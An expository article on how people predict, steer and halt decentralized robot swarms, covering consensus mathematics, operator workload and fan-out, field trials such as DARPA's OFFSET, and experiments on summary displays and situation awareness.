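# Human Control of Large Decentralized Autonomous Swarms

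## What is a swarm, and what does controlling one mean?

A swarm is a group of agents, usually robots, that coordinate without a central controller. Each robot follows local rules, reacting to what it senses or hears from its neighbours, and these reactions produce the movement of the whole group. Engineers took the idea from ant colonies and flocks of birds. *Human Interaction with Robot Swarms* (Kolling, Walker and colleagues, 2015), the first survey of how people direct swarms, explains that engineers value them because they keep working when single robots fail and can grow without a redesign. Proposed uses include environmental monitoring, search, surveillance and attack. In 2015 most swarms existed only in laboratories and simulators, but companies now fly cooperating drones outdoors. The defence firm Thales has begun flight trials of SwarmMaster, a system meant to let drones work together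 under a single operator, according to Aviation Week's *Thales Readies Drone Swarming System In Trials*.

The operator is the person who directs or supervises the swarm while it runs. According to Kolling and colleagues, an operator is useful because a person can notice where the automation falls short, may have information that the robots lack, and can communicate a change of purpose during a mission. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, add ethical judgement as another reason. Control is difficult because an operator nearly always wants the group to do something, such as cover a field or surround a building, while each robot's instructions describe only how that robot should respond to its surroundings.

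### Swarms and their lookalikes

People use the word "swarm" loosely. *Robotic Swarms*, a 2020 brief from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), finds no agreed definition and proposes a broad one: "multi-robot systems within which robots coordinate their actions" towards a common goal. This definition sets no minimum size, so two robots could qualify, and it includes groups that take orders from a central controller. *Commanding the Swarm* (Scharre, 2015) uses the term just as broadly. Its command models range from a central planner that tasks each robot individually, through squads with squad leaders and robots that decide by vote or auction, to robots that simply react to one another.

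The narrower definition used here covers only the decentralized end of that range, because the problem of control changes there. A person can read, correct or cancel a central planner's plan, but a decentralized swarm need not have such a plan in any robot or computer. According to Scharre, this means that an enemy cannot cripple or hijack the whole swarm by seizing a central controller, because there isn't one, and that the swarm's specific actions may be hard to foresee.

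A fleet of remotely piloted drones is not a swarm, however large it is, because a person steers each vehicle and the vehicles do not need to respond to one another. A centrally planned multi-robot team is not a swarm either. Kolling and colleagues describe such teams as having explicit goals, individual and group plans, and distinct roles, whereas a typical swarm robot could probably achieve little by itself.

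Drone light shows cause the most confusion because they look like swarms and are often called swarms. Ingenia's *How do drone displays work?* explains that designers draw a storyboard, engineers write a synchronised flight path for every drone, and a ground station transmits each drone's program before take-off. Some show drones also exchange data with their neighbours in the air, which makes them somewhat more like swarms, but the shapes still come from the storyboard. SAE's *Drone Swarms* (2020) distinguishes these pre-scripted displays from swarms that respond to their environment.

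An accident at a drone show in Orlando on 21 December 2024 showed the dependence on stored flight paths. Several drones went out of control, and one seriously injured a child. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* calls the fleet a "swarm", but the investigators' account, quoted by Fox News, describes problems with a preset flight plan: nobody had sent the file with the final flight paths, and the centre of the show was out of alignment.

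Some military demonstrations are also hard to classify. InternetUA (2026), relaying a Bloomberg article, describes a test by the company Auterion in which an operator picked five patches of pixels on a camera image of a tank and pressed a button. Five quadcopters then flew the last 200 metres on their own, each locked on to its own patch, and hit the tank with chalk charges. Bloomberg's reporter called this an autonomous swarm, but during that final run each drone was following a target that a person had assigned to it, and the attack as described did not require any drone to respond to the others.

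### Local rules and emergent behaviour

How local rules produce group behaviour is easiest to see in a model of animals. Couzin, Krause and colleagues (2002), in *Collective Memory and Spatial Sorting in Animal Groups*, simulated groups of 10 to 100 individuals, standing for fish or birds, that move at constant speed through three-dimensional space. Around each individual lie three zones, one outside the other:

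- If anyone is inside the innermost zone, the zone of repulsion, the individual turns away from them and disregards everybody else.
- If that zone is empty, it turns to match the headings of those in the middle zone, the zone of orientation.
- It also turns towards those in the outermost zone, the zone of attraction. With neighbours in both outer zones, it takes the average of the two directions.

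Each individual repeats this every tenth of a second. It has a limited turning speed, makes small random errors, and is usually blind to a cone of space behind it. The model includes nothing else, so individuals have no leader, no destination, and no information about the group as a whole.

Couzin and colleagues then varied the widths of the outer zones. With almost no zone of orientation, the individuals formed a disordered cluster that stayed together but didn't travel in any particular direction. They call only this pattern a "swarm", which is much narrower than the usual meaning. A fairly narrow zone of orientation inside a wide zone of attraction produced a torus, a ring in which everyone circles an empty middle, either clockwise or anticlockwise at random. Widening the zone of orientation further produced a travelling flock whose members kept changing places, and then a rigid, highly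 parallel formation. The switches between patterns were abrupt. Where both outer zones were narrow, the group was more likely than not to break into pieces.

No agent has a rule about circling, so the torus is an emergent behaviour, meaning a pattern of the whole group that arises from the agents' interactions and is not written in any one agent's rules. Emergent behaviour can be predictable, and anyone who has run this simulation knows which widths tend to give a ring. But reading the rules is a poor way to predict it, so somebody has to run the system or work out its mathematics first.

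Roboticists use close relatives of this model, although real robots have worse sensors and heavier bodies than its simulated animals. The best known is "boids", which Craig Reynolds devised in 1987 to animate flocks for computer graphics. Each boid avoids collisions, matches its neighbours' velocities and stays near their centre. In the experiments of *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026), a boids-based swarm also split into smaller groups in the trials where cohesion was low.

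### The neighbour graph and consensus

Whether a group holds together depends on who can sense whom. The neighbour graph records this: its points are the agents, and a link joins any two that can sense or hear each other. On top of the graph runs the most thoroughly studied local rule, consensus, in which each agent repeatedly moves its value, such as its heading, toward the average of its neighbours' values. Olfati-Saber, Fax and Murray (2007), in *Consensus and Cooperation in Networked Multi-Agent Systems*, bring the main results together. In continuous time, the value $x_i$ of agent $i$ changes at a rate equal to the sum of its neighbours' differences from it:

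$$\dot{x}_i = \sum_{j \in N_i} (x_j - x_i)$$

where $N_i$ is the set of agent $i$'s neighbours. A robot with a digital clock takes the same rule in steps:

$$x_i(k+1) = x_i(k) + \varepsilon \sum_{j \in N_i} \big(x_j(k) - x_i(k)\big)$$

The step size $\varepsilon$ must be smaller than one divided by the largest number of neighbours any agent has. With larger steps, the values can overshoot and never settle.

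Take three robots in a row, A, B and C. B can hear both of the others, but A and C are out of each other's range. Their headings are 0, 30 and 90 degrees. B has two neighbours, so $\varepsilon$ must be under 1/2; let it be 1/3. One step gives:

- A: 0 + (30 − 0)/3 = 10
- B: 30 + [(0 − 30) + (90 − 30)]/3 = 40
- C: 90 + (30 − 90)/3 = 70

The next step gives 20, 40 and 60, and the headings keep approaching 40, the average of the three starting headings. When links work in both directions, B's pull adds as much to A's heading as A's pull subtracts from B's, so the average stays the same. Olfati-Saber and colleagues prove that on any connected graph with two-way links, the agents approach the average of their starting values. No robot calculates that average or needs the total number of robots.

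How fast they agree depends on connectivity, a single number for how firmly the neighbour graph hangs together. To obtain it, write the graph as a table called the Laplacian matrix, with each agent's number of neighbours on the diagonal, −1 wherever two agents share a link, and 0 elsewhere:

$$L = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & 0 \\ -1 & 2 & -1 \\ 0 & -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues of this matrix (its characteristic stretching factors) are 0, 1 and 3. The smallest is always 0. The second smallest, usually written $\lambda_2$, is the connectivity, which is 1 for the three robots in a row. In the stepwise rule, if the step size is small enough, the slowest part of the disagreement is multiplied by $1 - \varepsilon\lambda_2$ at every step. Here that factor is 2/3, which is why the gap between A and the average went from 30 to 20.

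If A and C can also communicate with each other, connectivity rises to 3 and all three robots reach 40 degrees in a single step. If the link between B and C is broken instead, connectivity drops to zero and the swarm splits in two. A and B settle on 15 degrees, while C continues at 90.

A swarm can be poorly connected even when some of its robots have many neighbours. Olfati-Saber and colleagues compare two networks of 20 agents. In a ring where every agent has four neighbours, connectivity is 0.48. When the agents are scattered at random in a square and linked to those within a fixed distance, at least one agent has eight neighbours, but connectivity is only 0.25 because sparsely linked parts of the graph slow agreement across the whole network. Robots with short-range radios form networks like the second one, and the links change as the robots move. An operator who orders the robots to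 spread out therefore also weakens the network they use to coordinate. For this reason, Kolling and colleagues identify a swarm splitting into disconnected parts as a particular concern.

### Predicting, steering and halting

"Control" covers at least three abilities, and an operator can have one without the others.

Predicting a swarm means saying in advance what the group will do under a given command, accurately enough to choose between commands. The operator does not need to predict each robot's position. Kolling and colleagues treat some prediction of this kind as a requirement of supervision, with the necessary accuracy depending on the task.

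Steering a swarm means bringing it from its present state to one the operator has chosen, within the time and effort available. The outcome has to change when the operator's choice changes, so useful behavior that the swarm produces by itself does not count as steering. If part of the swarm breaks away before reaching the chosen state, the operator has steered only the part that arrives.

Halting a swarm means that, on command, every agent stops its task and reaches a safe state within a known time. Whether a halt meets that limit depends on the slowest or most remote robot. The safe state depends on the type of robot, since a ground robot can stop where it is, but a drone that cuts its motors falls.

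A person can easily have one of these abilities without the others. Someone with a switch that cuts all power can halt a swarm of ground robots without knowing what it was about to do. Someone who has watched a swarm gather at the same point a hundred times may predict its behavior perfectly but have no way to send it elsewhere. Meaningful human control is a more demanding standard than any one of these abilities. It requires people not only to be nominally in charge but also to be able to understand, direct and answer for what an autonomous system does.

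### The operator's levers

Kolling and colleagues sort the ways of influencing a swarm into four types. First, the operator can switch behaviours by choosing among algorithms stored on the robots, for instance from one that disperses them to one that gathers them. Second, the operator can change the parameters of the algorithm already running, such as the width of a zone of orientation. Third, the operator can alter the environment by placing something the robots will sense, often a virtual beacon or a digital imitation of ants' scent trails, which affects whichever robots come near. Fourth, the operator can drive leaders, which are agents that take the operator's input and influence the others through their neighbours. The consensus rule shows why this could work, since if one agent holds its value fixed and the rest keep averaging, the rest end up at its value. If two leaders hold different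 values, the swarm does not reach agreement.

Stopping is not on their list. It is better treated as a fifth lever than as one more behaviour to switch to, because a stop command fails if a few robots miss it, while a command to disperse can still succeed. Operators can also set time and area limits before launch, which, as UNIDIR points out, may shape what the swarm does without any direct instruction to it.

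Recent interfaces combine these types of control. *Fluidic Body* (2026) surveys methods that include placing beacons, assigning tasks to groups, teleoperating the whole group and describing a target pattern. It observes that in most of them the operator specifies geometry, either a place to reach or a shape to hold. In the method it proposes, the operator moves a hand to change the properties of an imaginary fluid, a parameter change designed to feel like handling a material. The same robots can then flow around an obstacle or push an object.

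### Size and autonomy

The number of agents in a swarm and how much each agent decides for itself can increase independently, but talk of ever larger and more autonomous swarms conflates them.

The members of a very large group may decide almost nothing for themselves. On 3 February 2026 a company in Hefei, China, flew 22,580 drones from a single computer, a record reported by DroneXL (2026). In May three Chinese companies flew 33,615 at once. The Guinness World Records entry *Most remote controlled multirotors/drones airborne simultaneously* uses the phrases "distributed control" and "a single swarm", but the number of drones aloft is not evidence of how much any of them decided. By 2015 Harvard researchers had built a swarm of over a thousand robots, each with little autonomy; Scharre describes them as simple machines making simple formations.

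A single machine, on the other hand, can decide a good deal. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reports on a Swedish drone that chose and hit a target using a map that a person had drawn. In a test in Oklahoma, Shield AI's Hivemind software flew a team of two types of drone. According to the company, as reported in InternetUA's *ШІ вперше керував бойовими дронами у системі рою* (2026), the software replanned routes and reassigned targets in flight with no human input.

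Adding robots and adding autonomy create different problems for the operator. With more robots, the operator has more to watch, any influence must travel along a longer chain of neighbours, and a stop command must reach more machines. The number may also change during a mission, as Hunt and colleagues note, when robots fail or leave for other work. More autonomy changes what a command specifies. The drones in a light show follow a path, whereas a robot that picks its own targets receives a purpose and works out the path itself, so the operator can predict less from the command. Autonomy can also save the operator effort. *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* describes direct teleoperation as giving the most authority but requiring the most attention. Its participants tried both direct control and a more automated mode, then asked for a hybrid in which they could take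 over when the swarm split or scattered.

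## How many robots can one person supervise?

The number of robots one person can supervise depends mostly on how often the operator has to deal with them one at a time. Kolling and colleagues express this with the notation computer scientists use to describe how quickly an algorithm's running time grows with the size of the problem. Here, the size of the problem is the number of robots, n, and the notation describes how quickly the operator's effort of deciding and acting grows with n.

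### How effort grows

The operator's effort is constant, written O(1), when one command can direct every robot. An operator who outlines a search area on a map does the same work for ten robots as for a thousand, if the robots divide the area among themselves and avoid collisions without help.

An operator's effort grows in proportion to the number of robots, O(n), when each robot needs separate attention. Kolling and colleagues give the examples of rescue robots that search separate regions independently and of a person who must authorise each weapon release in turn. Effort also grew this way in Auterion's test, where the operator marked a separate spot for each drone. Doubling the number of robots doubles the work, but a second operator can take over half of the robots.

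The operator's effort grows faster than the number of robots, O(>n), when the robots affect one another and the operator has to manage those effects. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of two vehicles pushing a box by its corners. The operator has to keep switching between them to move the box and straighten it. If the operator has to keep every pair of robots apart, doubling the group from ten to twenty raises the number of pairs to check from 45 to 190, about four times as many. Adding operators helps less than it would with independent robots, because robots under different operators can still get in each other's way.

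A decentralized swarm should fall in the constant class, since neighbouring robots interact through local rules. Pendleton's master's thesis, *Human-Swarm Interaction* (2013), offers some experimental support for this. Operators' workload stayed stable as the swarm grew, although it depended on the style of interaction.

Hunt and colleagues tested how well people could watch a swarm without commanding it. They showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones flocking across a map. In each clip one drone vanished, and participants had to name its colour and rate their workload from 1 to 7. When the number of drones changed by only two or four between clips, accuracy showed no clear pattern. When it changed by eight, people were less accurate than usual for that swarm size after an increase and more accurate after a decrease. After small decreases, participants rated the smaller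 swarm as at least as demanding as a swarm of the same size that had not changed.

The vanishing-drone task measures how many individual drones a person can follow. It is not a realistic job, because software could flag most real failures without human help, as Hunt and colleagues acknowledge. They also consider it impractical to name a universal maximum, because the limit varies with the task, the interface and the swarm's behaviour.

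### Fan-out and sub-swarms

For robots that need individual attention, researchers estimate the maximum with a quantity called fan-out. It depends on two times. Neglect time, NT, is how long a robot can go unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time, IT, is how long the operator needs to service it. Then:

$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{NT + IT}{IT} = \frac{NT}{IT} + 1$$

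Suppose each robot can manage alone for 60 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of service. After servicing one robot, the operator has time to service six others before the first needs attention again. One operator can therefore supervise 60/10 + 1 = 7 robots, a number called the fan-out.

An operator working at this limit has no spare time. Seven robots at 10 seconds each fill the whole 70-second cycle, so if one takes 20 seconds, every robot after it waits too long. The formula also leaves out the time needed to notice which robot needs help and remember what it was doing. Measured limits are still about this size. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (Becker, Ertel and McLurkin, 2014) summarises a 2004 experiment by Olsen and Wood in which the benefit of adding robots levelled off at about eight. Taranta and colleagues cite a range of eight to twelve from later work.

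Better autonomy raises fan-out by lengthening neglect time. If the robots in the example could work alone for ten minutes, the operator could handle 61 of them. Group commands also raise fan-out, by spreading one interaction over many robots. If the same ten seconds of attention serves a sub-swarm of ten, the operator can handle seven sub-swarms, or 70 robots.

The limit of seven still holds, but it now applies to sub-swarms. Making a sub-swarm larger adds no work for the operator, so a job that needs one group in one place can use more robots without more commands. But a job that needs ten robots at each of twenty buildings gives the operator twenty sub-swarms to supervise. Kolling and colleagues therefore place the effort of commanding a divided swarm somewhere between O(1) and O(n), "or potentially worse". It could be worse if the sub-swarms cross paths or compete for the same robots,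 since even seven sub-swarms form 21 pairs. According to Hunt and colleagues, operators also often need access to individual robots to diagnose faults, even when a summary display has reduced their workload.

### One signal for 500 robots

Becker and colleagues tested what people can do when every robot receives the same input. In their online game, SwarmControl.net, players used the arrow keys to push all the simulated disc-shaped robots in the same way. The site had hosted more than 11,000 sessions when they reported the results. The robots had no autonomy and no rules for responding to their neighbours, so they were not a swarm in the sense used here. Becker and colleagues had in mind microscopic machines for uses such as drug delivery. These machines are too small to carry much computing, and an outside field moves them all at once.

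In one game, players used between 1 and 500 robots to push a hexagonal block through an S-shaped maze. The robots' total area, top speed and combined pushing force stayed the same whatever their number. Players finished fastest with about 130 robots, although Becker and colleagues had expected more robots to do the job faster. The optimum may come from the relative sizes of the robots, the block and the obstacles, so there is no reason to expect 130 to be best elsewhere. But the result does show that a job can take longer with more robots even when the keys are no harder to press.

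In another game, players controlled 100 robots using one of four displays. Those who saw only the group's average position and an ellipse showing its spread finished fastest, followed by those who saw only the average. Players who could see every robot came third, and test players described following all 100 as overwhelming. Players who saw only an outline around the outermost robots were slowest. A single robot lagging behind an obstacle could stretch the outline so much that it no longer showed where most of the group was.

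Completion time also depended on the style of control. When players built a small pyramid of blocks with 16 robots, the median time was four times longer if they could only repel the robots from a point than if they could attract them to it. Random jostling did much less harm than expected. Completion times rose by only 40% even when the jostling was twice as strong as the player's own push.

The advantage of the shared signal disappeared once players had to position robots individually. Players arranged 1 to 10 robots into a pattern, using an obstacle to separate them, and completion time grew roughly in proportion to the number of robots. The true growth may be steeper, because the site recorded only completed attempts, and these became rarer as the number of robots increased. But patterns of five or more robots had a hole in the middle, so some of the added difficulty may have come from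 the shape rather than the number of robots.

### Field trials with 50 to 174 vehicles

A large number of robots per person means little unless the person was supervising them. A single computer ran the record light show in Hefei, but nobody could have attended to its drones individually. To interpret the trials below, readers need to know what the person did after launch and whether the vehicles coordinated among themselves.

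Timothy Chung and colleagues at the US Naval Postgraduate School flew fifty drones at once, in work published in 2016. According to Taranta and colleagues, a team of two controlled them. That averages 25 aircraft per person, but two people can share the work, so the flights don't show that one person could have managed fifty. The number of operators also doesn't show how much the aircraft coordinated with each other without human input.

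Chung later managed OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a programme of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). Two teams built mixed groups of drones and ground robots and tested them in mock towns that the army uses for training. The last exercise took place at Fort Campbell in November 2021. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, measured the workload of one team's supervisors there and concluded that one person can supervise a swarm of that size.

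The supervisor, whom the team called the swarm commander, wore a virtual reality headset and looked down on a model of the town with the vehicles moving through it. The vehicles had to find coded tags that stood for intelligence, hostile people, explosives and other things, some of which could disable a vehicle.

The commander did not make most decisions about individual vehicles. The team prepared a mission plan in phases beforehand, and the commander chose when to start each phase. Between phases, the commander could order "tactics", such as surveying a building, going to a place, stopping or returning to the launch area. Unless the commander named particular vehicles, a central program called the dispatcher picked suitable ones nearby. The vehicles then planned their own routes, tried to get around blockages and swapped places when batteries ran low. In an interview for Oregon State University's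 *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, Adams compared the commander to a quarterback who picks a ready-made play and adjusts it. Starting a prepared plan took one button press and caused no visible change in workload.

The commander also had help from a team member responsible for saying which plans and tactics to issue, and from others who monitored safety and changed batteries. The commander did supervise the vehicles, following events and intervening throughout, but they were not a decentralized swarm, because the dispatcher assigned many of the tasks and the vehicles communicated through a base station.

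The figure of 100 also needs care. On 16 November, one commander had 91 real vehicles available and used 74 of them in the first 35 minutes, many of them more than once. The team then added 30 simulated vehicles, and the commander deployed 103 different vehicles, at least 12 of them simulated. That is the total for the two-hour shift, not the number active at once. The next day a commander did have more than 100 vehicles on tasks at once, but all of them were simulated because the network for the real ones kept failing. The largest shift, with 140 real and 50 simulated vehicles, had two commanders, who divided the town and deployed 110.

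### What overloaded the commanders

To estimate workload, Adams and colleagues recorded the commanders' heart rate, breathing, posture and voice, and the noise around them. Every five seconds, software turned these measurements into a score from 0 to 100, with 60 or more counting as overload. Across twelve shifts, four of them with simulated vehicles only, 377 of 12,181 usable scores (about 3.1%) indicated overload.

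This percentage is only a rough guide. The eye tracker did not fit with the headset, so the researchers filled in visual workload with an average from a model of a different supervision task. Vision was probably one of the heaviest demands on the commander, and a fixed average misses the peaks in that demand. Stress, meanwhile, seems to have inflated the estimates of physical workload. Both commanders had also helped to develop the system and used its interface every week, so their scores are weak evidence of how a newly trained operator would cope.

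The timing of the overloads is more informative than their total. On 16 November, the commander launched the vehicles in a rush while official visitors watched, and many vehicles blocked one another near the launch area. Normally the commander would have given them time to clear the jams on their own, but because the visitors were waiting, he or she began clearing the jams by hand. During this 35-minute period, 16% of the scores were overloads, compared with under 5% for the rest of the shift.

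The longest overload, on 17 November, lasted four minutes and fifteen seconds, while the commander was trying to issue orders through a failing system. Later in that shift, in gusts of 28 miles per hour, drones of an older model began falling almost as soon as they launched. The interface was not receiving the vehicles' positions, and the commander could not begin recalling the other drones of that model until about six minutes after launch.

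In interviews after the exercise, one commander described feeling "red lined" when he or she had to issue a constant stream of manual orders and could not trust the automatic choice of vehicles. In one early shift, the dispatcher assigned both real and simulated drones, so the commander had to pick out only simulated ones, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew. A task that should have taken one command for the whole group instead required checking each drone, so the effort grew with the number of drones.

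Failures, interactions between vehicles, and doubts about the automation all pushed the commanders towards overload, even when few or no vehicles were flying. The number of robots one person can supervise when everything works is therefore a poor guide to staffing, because the same swarm may need several people when many of its robots fail together.

### Higher ratios and who else was there

The other OFFSET team, from Northrop Grumman, reported an even higher ratio. At the same final exercise, according to Taranta and colleagues, one user controlled 174 vehicles, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. That user, the swarm operator, turned a mission plan into tactics. A swarm commander made and revised the plan, and a "swarm health engineer" watched the network and dealt with faults in individual machines. A field operations officer and support staff handled launch, recovery and repairs. The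 team settled on these roles over five field experiments by finding out how much responsibility one person could handle without being overloaded. The ratio of 174 to one therefore leaves out the other people who shared the supervision.

This system was more decentralized in its communications than in its command. Its vehicles could message each other directly, without a central access point, and their software could bid for tasks. But the tactics came from the operator's software, and Taranta and colleagues say "multi-robot system" describes it more accurately than "swarm robotics" does.

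In a test with delivery drones, pilots supervised a comparable number with less strain. Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024), in *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, tested pilots from the drone delivery company Wing in the company's simulator for two one-hour sessions. The design called for 25 to 30 drones in flight in the first session and 80 to 100 in the second. During each session, crewed aircraft came near and the weather turned bad. Overall workload generally stayed in the normal range and did not differ significantly between the conditions. The researchers conclude that they have debunked the theory that more drones mean worse performance.

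That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Only six pilots took part in the busier session, so the comparison could easily have missed a moderate effect. The busier session always came second, after the pilots had had an hour's practice. The drones were making separate deliveries, so the pilot had no group behaviour to understand. The pilot watched the sky and the weather and decided whether to pause operations, which takes the same effort for 100 drones as for 25. The study is good evidence that one person can oversee many reliable drones when the only decisions left to that person apply to all the drones at once.

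### Claims from the war in Ukraine

The pressure to increase the number of robots per operator is strongest in Ukraine, where the armed forces are short of people. Mukhina (2026), in *One pilot, five bombers*, reports that Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian drone unit, assigns one operator to a raid by five bombers. This greatly reduces the number of pilots needed, but five is fewer than the eight or so robots that people have managed individually in experiments. We can't infer from the number whether the bombers coordinate with one another, because one operator could plausibly handle five that don't.

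Fink and Westlake (2026) write in *NATO Drones* that Ukraine already uses drone swarm systems. One system now in use at the front, however, relies on central planning. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes its use for carrying cargo. The operator marks an area on a map, and the system calculates collision-free routes for the whole group. The drones take off one after another and fly to the area without GPS. The operator can switch between them with one click and flies them by hand only in the final minutes. The ministry credits the system with helping the Da Vinci Wolves battalion double its cargo deliveries within a month.

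The operator's effort therefore doesn't depend on the number of drones for most of the journey, but is proportional to it at the end. Suppose each drone needs three minutes of manual flying on arrival. If six arrive together, the operator is busy for 18 minutes, and the last drone waits 15 minutes while its battery runs down. Staggered take-offs can prevent the queue, but one person can still bring in only one drone every three minutes.

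## How well can a swarm's behaviour be predicted?

One command can direct any number of robots, but it is useful only if the operator can roughly predict how they will respond. Operators can learn to do this by watching a swarm respond to commands many times. Engineers can also predict some of the swarm's behaviour before launch by analysing the robots' rules mathematically.

### Learning by watching

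In an experiment by Tabibian, Lewis and colleagues (2014), *Towards a Cognitively-based Analytic Model of Human Control of Swarms*, people had to predict which of two commands would work better. *Abstraction of analytical models from cognitive models of human control*, by Sycara, Lebiere and colleagues, describes the design. On each trial, participants saw twenty simulated robots and some obstacles scattered across a map, then told the whole swarm either to gather or to spread out. The robots left trails as they moved, and the better command was the one whose trails covered more of the map. Participants tried both commands in each of the first ten trials, but in the next fifty they chose one and saw only its result. Forty-eight of the fifty people recruited online finished.

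According to Kolling and colleagues, participants improved from an average of 60% correct to 80% over the fifty trials, where guessing would give 50%. The rule they had to learn was fairly simple. Robots that start far apart usually cover more ground by gathering, and robots that start close together cover more by spreading out. Most mistakes came on layouts where the two commands would have covered almost the same area. Participants mostly ignored the obstacles, which had little effect on the result anyway.

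Participants may have learned less than the improvement suggests. Everyone saw nearly the same layouts in the same order, so easier layouts near the end would look like learning. Ten of the last twenty trials also used slightly altered training layouts, for which participants had already seen both answers. Choosing the better of two commands is also much easier than predicting where the robots will go.

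Walker (2017) tested that harder kind of prediction in *Improving Operator Recognition and Prediction of Emergent Swarm Behaviors*. Twenty-six people watched 256 simulated robots gather, flock or disperse for 30 seconds. As they watched, they drew on a touch screen the outline they expected the swarm to have at the end, and they could revise it as often as they liked. Each drawing's score was the area shared by the drawn and actual outlines, as a percentage of the total area the two covered together. The average scores were 66% for dispersing, 43% for gathering and 40% for flocking.

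Some of this difference comes from the scoring, because the same error lowers the score more when the outline is small. A square 10 metres wide that is drawn 2 metres too far to one side scores 67%, while a 5-metre square with the same error scores 43%. Dispersing swarms cover a large area, so participants could be just as far off and still score better. But flocking also seems hard to predict early on, because the robots need time to agree on a direction. For drawings made in the first 15 seconds, the average score was 25% for flocking and 63% for dispersing.

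People are better at recognising a pattern than at predicting where it will end up. In another of Walker's experiments, 72 people watched videos of 2,048 robots, some of which ignored the rules and moved at random. On average, participants could still name the pattern when about 85% of the robots were moving at random, which left about 300 following the rules. They did worst on videos in which every robot moved at random, often reporting a pattern that wasn't there, although the comparison is a little unfair because the videos with a real pattern included some easy ones. An operator who makes this mistake could wait for a flock to form when the robots aren't flocking.

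### Does the operator need to see every robot?

Radio links limit how much information a swarm can send back. Nunnally, Walker and colleagues (2012), in *Human Influence of Robotic Swarms with Bandwidth and Localization Issues*, tested how much of it operators need. Their companion report, *Robotic Swarm Connectivity with Human Operation and Bandwidth Limitations*, describes 25 participants who each guided 30 simulated robots in search of six coloured targets. Participants clicked on a point for the robots to head towards, and the robots then averaged their headings with those of neighbours within four metres. Each participant completed three ten-minute sessions, in random order, with different displays:

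- In the low-bandwidth session, one robot at a time reported its position, and the screen kept the last 21 reports.
- In the medium-bandwidth session, the screen showed a summary: an ellipse marking the swarm's centre and spread, with a figure for how much the robots' headings varied.
- In the high-bandwidth session, every robot reported its position and heading twice a second.

Participants did poorly with the low-bandwidth display and about equally well with the other two. With only 25 people, this doesn't prove that the summary was just as good. The summary also included more than an average, since up to four robots could send updates every half second, so a group that had broken away could still report, and the screen showed what share of each group could sense a target. An operator who saw only one centre and one average heading might do worse.

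Walker's participants also predicted the swarm's final outline as well from a summary as from a full display, scoring 51.2% and 50.5%. The summary showed the swarm's centre, an ellipse around the whole swarm and another around its middle half. Participants scored about 46% when they saw only a few selected robots. In another test, 21 people steered a flock of 256 robots around obstacles. They reached the goal about as quickly with the summary as with the full display, but they judged the swarm's heading most accurately when they could see every robot. The summary did not show heading, so operators need a summary that includes whatever they have to predict.

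Summaries may work well because people tend to see a swarm as a single thing. Brown, Goodrich and colleagues propose in *Two Invariants of Human-Swarm Interaction* that the state of the whole group is the basic thing people perceive. Several of Walker's participants said they unfocused their eyes to find the pattern. A display can also show some predictions of the swarm's behaviour, and Kolling and colleagues report that a predictive display helped operators whose link to the swarm was slow.

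### Situation awareness

Situation awareness is an operator's ability to perceive what is happening, understand it and predict what will happen in the near future. *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues, 2025) measured it in 31 people who used a tablet to help 20 simulated robots find a target. The robots could search on their own but could not detect certain hazards, which disabled any robot that entered them. Participants received messages about the hazards and marked areas of the map for the robots to avoid. They could also swipe the screen to push nearby robots.

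The hazards appeared at scattered points, moved around or spread like a fire. Each participant faced each type of hazard twice, for five minutes at a time. The software paused every task twice and hid the screen while participants answered 14 questions, such as where the robots were and how many would get near the target in the next few seconds.

On the second attempt, participants with higher awareness scores tended to finish with their robots closer to the target (a correlation of −0.61, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). The correlations for perception and projection were −0.64 and −0.60, compared with −0.32 for understanding. This fits the idea that prediction helps operators but doesn't prove it, because people who are good at such games may do well at both the questions and the task. Another reason for caution is that the researchers concentrated on the second attempt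 partly because more of its correlations were significant.

According to the paper's abstract, performance improved with practice, but this was true only for scattered hazards, where the median distance from the target fell from 7.8 metres to 2.5. The distance did not change reliably with spreading hazards, and it rose from 2.4 metres to 9.5 with moving hazards. Overall awareness scores did not change reliably either. In the two-choice experiment, by contrast, the same simple rule worked throughout, so people could learn it through practice.

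It is also unclear whether participants knew how aware they were. The paper gives a correlation of −0.51 between measured awareness and participants' own ratings, which would mean that more aware people tended to rate themselves lower, but the text describes the opposite relationship.

### What a summary display hides

Wattearachchi and colleagues measured performance by the distance from the target to the average position of the robots that hazards had not disabled. A participant who lost fifteen robots but brought the other five to the target would therefore score better than one who kept all twenty and left them three metres away. The team analysed robot losses in a separate paper, but an operator who had only the average would not know about the losses.

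A measure of spread helps, but very different swarms can have the same spread. Take 100 robots along a straight line, with a display that gives their centre and the standard deviation of their positions. All of these arrangements have a standard deviation of about 50 metres:

- The robots are evenly spaced along 173 metres.
- The robots have split into two tight groups of 50, 100 metres apart.
- Ninety-nine robots are close together and one is 500 metres away.

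The evenly spaced swarm may need no help. The divided swarm has to be brought back together, and its displayed centre lies in the gap, where there are no robots. In the third swarm, the straggler moves the centre by only five metres, so the operator may not realise that anything is wrong.

A swarm's average heading can hide a subgroup that is moving differently. If 90 robots fly north while 10 circle, the circling robots' headings largely cancel out and the average still points north. The circling increases the variation in headings, but ordinary steering errors would too.

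Connectivity has a similar weakness. In the bandwidth experiment, single robots broke away early and often, which would have kept the connectivity of the whole swarm at zero. Nunnally and colleagues therefore measured only the largest connected group, provided it held more than half the robots. This measure is reasonable for comparing displays, but an operator relying on it could see a well-connected swarm even after 14 of the 30 robots had broken away.

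A better display would show the number of separate groups and the size of each. Software can count the groups from the Laplacian matrix, which has one zero eigenvalue for each. But it can build the matrix only from the links it has data on, and a robot that has lost all contact can't report that it is missing. So the display also needs a list of every robot launched and the time each one last reported.

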